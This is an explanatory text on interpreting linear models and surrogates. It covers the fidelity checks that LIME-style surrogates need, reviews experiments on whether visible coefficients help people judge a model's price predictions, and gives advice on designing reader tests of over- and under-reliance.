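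Suppose the complex model computes x², and we want to explain its output at x = 1. If we sample evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and weight all points equally, a linear surrogate has a slope of 2 and an R² of 0.98. If we sample between −2 and 4, the slope is still 2, but R² is only 0.63. The second surrogate is wrong about the direction of the effect for negative values, where raising x lowers the output. Someone who saw only the coefficient couldn't tell the good approximation from the poor one.

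A surrogate therefore needs a fidelity check that an ordinary linear model doesn't. The check compares the surrogate's predictions with the complex model's on new cases from the region the explanation is supposed to cover. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² for this, where 1 means a perfect match and a negative value means that predicting a constant would do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the typical gap between the two models' predictions on 50,000 synthetic cases near the point being explained.

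LIME's explanations can give poor results when used to make predictions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested this with explanations of positive predictions on three credit datasets. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%, while the other methods tested produced no false positives.

A model can match another model's outputs without matching its computation. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

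An invented example shows how this could happen. A risk score uses only age, and gives 9 points to people aged 20 and 3 points to people aged 40 or 60. There are equal numbers of people at each age. One group makes up 80% of the 20-year-olds and 20% of the others. A linear surrogate with age and group as inputs adds 1.1 points for belonging to the group, because a straight line for age underestimates the scores of the young. The surrogate explains 78% of the variance in the scores, but its coefficient on group corresponds to nothing in the original formula.

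Someone with access to the original model can catch this by changing one person's group and running the model again. If the score stays the same, the model doesn't use group directly. Someone without access can use the surrogate only to describe patterns in the scores. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Fidelity to a model also isn't fidelity to the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate it. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. These are the results for the actual costs:

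| Model | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

If the network's errors had been uncorrelated with the inputs, the two linear models would have had the same coefficients. The surrogate reproduced the part of the network's errors that a linear formula can express, as a faithful imitation should. This example shows that a high fidelity score can't justify using a surrogate's coefficients to explain the outcome, though one network on one dataset doesn't show how often the gap is this large.

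Fidelity can also stay the same while the network gets worse. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. Its surrogate was about equally faithful in the middle and high-income ranges, with an R² of about 0.65. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the high range.

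### Match the question to the quantity

Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on confounded inputs, and a developer who asks which inputs are safe to remove. No single score can answer all three questions. Raskutti and colleagues add that methods shouldn't be substituted for each other, or compared in a benchmark, unless they target the same definition of relevance.

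| Question | Quantity that answers it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model's output change if only this input changes? | The coefficient; in logistic regression, it applies to the sum | No other term uses the same input |
| How much did this input move one prediction away from a comparison case? | Coefficient × (value − comparison value); with the average as the comparison, this is the marginal Shapley value | The explanation names the comparison case |
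| How does learning this input change what we expect the model to predict? | The conditional Shapley value | The analyst has estimated the relationships among the inputs well |
| Do predictions differ between groups? | The difference in average predictions | The data represent the people the model will score |
| Does part of the model stand in for a protected attribute? | The association and influence of combinations of terms | The analyst has data on the attribute and can defend the thresholds |
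| Is the input related to the outcome on its own? | The marginal association | The sample is representative, and the measure suits the shape of the relationship |
| Does the input add information once we know the others? | The coefficient with its confidence interval | The linear form fits, and the coefficient is stable |
| Would the model predict worse without the input? | The change in error on new cases after refitting | The answer applies only to this type of model and this measure of error |
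| What would happen to the outcome if someone changed the input? | A causal effect, from an experiment or a model designed to estimate it | Random assignment, or a defensible choice of which variables to hold fixed |
| How does a complex model behave near one case? | The coefficients of a local surrogate | High fidelity on new cases from the same region |

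## Test whether seeing the coefficients helps the reader

A lender may be wrong to assume that loan officers will decide better if they can see the coefficients, even when the model passes the earlier checks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested that kind of assumption in four experiments with 3,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before running them.

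### Apartment prices with a visible or a hidden model

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms, the floor area and the maintenance fee, and they had help from a linear model. The smaller version of the model used two of those facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

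The larger version kept these numbers and added the other six inputs. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the two-input or the eight-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and gave a fifth group no model. They rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which both models' rounded predictions were the same. On those apartments, the four groups with a model differed only in how the model looked.

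The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms with the floor area held fixed, and does not account for the living space they would take up. Participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million from either model.

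The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Two unusual apartments always came last. This design measured three outcomes separately:

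- Simulation: how close people's guesses came to the model's predictions.
- Reliance: how closely their own estimates followed the model on ordinary apartments, where following it was a good idea.
- Error detection: how far they moved away from the model on unusual apartments, where its prediction was much too high.

### What the visible coefficients changed

The 2021 conference version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

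| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

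The visible two-input model was the easiest to simulate (p < 0.001), and the visible eight-input model was the hardest. People who could see its whole formula guessed its output less accurately than people who had only the practice apartments to learn from. That comparison was unplanned, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment.

The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one. Instead, people followed the hidden model more closely, but only by $4,000, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half of the time (p = 0.5). Every group would have done better by copying the model, whose error on these apartments averaged about $180,000. People with the visible two-input model did say they were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model were in that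 model's.

On the three-bathroom apartment, the groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated figure than people who didn't (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to correct it more. The effect was small, since seeing the coefficients accounted for less than 1% of the variance in how far people moved from the prediction.

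The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the models predicted $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors (p < 0.001), but their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's. These results are hard to interpret together, because an estimate between the true price and the model's prediction gets closer to the prediction as its error grows.

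The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and recruited 750 new participants. The main results were the same. People simulated the visible two-input model best, didn't follow it more closely than the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.63), and corrected the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less when they saw coefficients (p < 0.001). Visibility now accounted for about 3% of the variance. The difference in stated confidence disappeared, which is a reason to measure what people do rather than rely on their confidence ratings.

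### Estimating before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model and its predictions and revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a standard measure from research on advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure distinguishes people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along.

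The average was 0.64 for the visible two-input model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-input one, again not a significant difference (p = 0.2). Across all four groups, though, people who saw coefficients moved more towards the model than people who didn't (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients had strayed about $12,000 further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Neither comparison was among the hypotheses, and their results conflict, so it remains unclear whether seeing coefficients makes people rely on a model more or less.

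This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment as well as the others did (p = 0.85). Estimating first may have made them look carefully at each apartment before the formula could distract them. But this experiment also had fewer practice apartments and left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Nobody was randomly assigned to estimate first or not, so the advice to do so is reasonable but not firmly established.

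People absorbed coefficients quickly in a small pilot. Participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. Those who could see the two-input model's coefficients made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, which they hadn't yet seen. They had probably learned that a bathroom was worth $350,000. That helps when the coefficient is right, but a wrong coefficient could make people's own estimates worse.

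### Pointing out the unusual cases

The fourth experiment used only the two-input model and 800 new participants. When shown the unusual apartments, half of them also saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction. The researchers added another invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1.14 million.

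| Apartment and message | Average estimate, coefficients visible | Average estimate, coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected the model by about $110,000 less on each apartment (p < 0.001). The message removed the gap for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, a gap of about $50,000 remained, which could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The message also lowered the estimates of people who saw no coefficients, so it helps whether or not the formula is visible.

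### Was it information overload?

The researchers' explanation is that the coefficients filled the screen with detail, so people failed to notice the three bathrooms. The effect of the message fits this, as do the results of the first two experiments, where people who saw eight coefficients simulated the model worst, relied on it least and made the largest price errors.

They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Someone who had correctly worked out $1.5 million would therefore have started from a higher number than someone who had guessed $1.2 million. Anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the gap, because the gap also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's prediction.

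If overload keeps people from noticing the number of bathrooms, eight coefficients should do so more than two. But in the first experiment, the number of inputs had no significant effect on how far people corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment. Two coefficients and a constant are also not much information to take in.

People may instead have noticed the bathrooms and accepted the price because the formula gave a reason for it. Anyone who has read that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may find $1.5 million sensible for an apartment with three. A message telling people to think again would weaken this effect too. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers didn't measure attention or ask people how they had reasoned. A simple follow-up could ask participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. If overload is the cause,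 people who saw coefficients should remember the number less often than people who didn't.

A less crowded screen should help people who overlook the problem, but it won't help those who find the formula convincing.

### How far the result carries

The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for accuracy. Each spent one short session on one task. The four experiments used only three unusual apartments, and all three relied on the same bathroom coefficient. Two were invented and had no true price, so nobody can say how large a correction would have been right.

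Details of the models may also have mattered. The eight-input model had a negative coefficient on the total number of rooms because bedrooms and bathrooms were already separate inputs. Someone who read the coefficient as "more rooms lower the price" may have concluded that the model was broken.

The researchers designed the unusual apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. That weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. The same coefficients can therefore help an analyst look for a model's weak points and still hinder someone who prices one apartment after another.

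### Other displays and professional readers

Later studies also found that visible weights can help people predict a model's output, but the benefit depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 members of the public to predict a neural network's classifications of wines and mushrooms. Participants were shown linear weights, a decision tree or both, each approximating the network. Weights helped most with the wines, where the relationships were fairly linear, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people simulated trees better than logistic regressions.

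People also vary a lot. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants with fully correct explanations predicted a model's output correctly 69% of the time on average, but they fell into two groups, one that was right most of the time and one that stayed close to guessing. A lender that reports only an average could miss that half of its loan officers get nothing from the display.

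*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tried a different display for house prices, which starts from similar houses with known prices and adjusts each price step by step for the differences, as property valuers do. Users estimated prices more accurately with it than with a linear regression fitted to the same houses. The comparison favoured the new display, though, because its steps followed a nonlinear model that the regression could only approximate. For a linear model, the adjustments would be the coefficients multiplied by the differences. Such a display might still help, since a reader who sees $700,000 added for two bathrooms may question it, but someone would have to test that.

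Some evidence also supports Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people should have trusted the model more on ordinary cases. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes another house-price task in which people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

The evidence from professionals is mixed and mostly concerns other kinds of explanation:

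- *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained nothing significant. It also cites clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.
- Clinicians in workshops for *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) said that LIME's displays of input weights could be confusing and take too long to read in a busy clinic, especially when they had to judge how several inputs combined.
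- In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers expected clinicians to want the inner workings of a model that assessed infants from videos. The clinicians wanted to see which parts of the video had raised the risk, so that they could watch them again and judge for themselves.

None of these results shows what an experienced loan officer would do with a table of coefficients, which is a reason to test a display with the people who will use it.

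### Why agreement with the model is a poor score

Counting how often readers follow the model is not enough to measure whether coefficients help, because the model is sometimes wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records both whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it.

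Suppose a lender gives its loan officers 20 past applications. The model's advice is right on 15 and wrong on 5, and these are the average results:

| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 75% |

Agreement rises by 20 percentage points, but the officers make the same number of correct decisions. They accept more good advice but catch fewer mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on what each kind of mistake costs the lender.

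### Designing a reader test

1. **Pick the decision and the cases.** Give the intended readers past cases with known outcomes, so that no applicant or patient is at risk. Write down beforehand how large a benefit would justify showing the coefficients.
2. **Include a group that doesn't see the coefficients.** Assign readers at random, and give both groups the same cases and predictions. Letting each person try both versions is risky, because people remember coefficients, as the pilot showed. If there are too few professionals for two groups, have everyone use the hidden version first, and bear in mind that some of any later improvement may come from practice.
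3. **Plant errors of several kinds.** Use the coefficients to find cases where the model should fail, such as an unusual combination of inputs. Add a typing error, and a case where the reader knows something important that the model doesn't. Scatter these among ordinary cases, and keep them rare enough that readers don't start to expect them.
4. **Record an estimate before the model appears.** This makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice. One dataset described in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) follows this design, with 437 people who each priced 12 houses unaided and then revised their estimates with AI help. It covers 240 different houses, so a few odd ones can't decide the result. If readers won't make their own estimate first in normal use, add groups that skip this step.
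5. **Test simulation separately.** Ask readers to predict the model's output only after they have made all their decisions, so that their guesses can't act as anchors.
6. **Score the outcomes separately.** For quantities, record the direction of each correction on the planted errors. If the model's price is too high, an estimate that is higher still is not a correction. Report how the scores are spread as well as the averages.
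7. **Ask what readers noticed.** After the last case, ask what was odd about the planted ones. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) also asks people to choose, from six options, the range of an input where the model makes large errors. Guessing gives one right answer in six.

A smaller effect takes more readers to detect. In the fourth apartment experiment, the gap was about $110,000 and individual estimates had a standard deviation of roughly $300,000. A test would need about 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. A hospital with 15 specialists can't run such a test on its own, but it can find out whether any of them catch the planted errors, and ask those who miss them what they were looking at.
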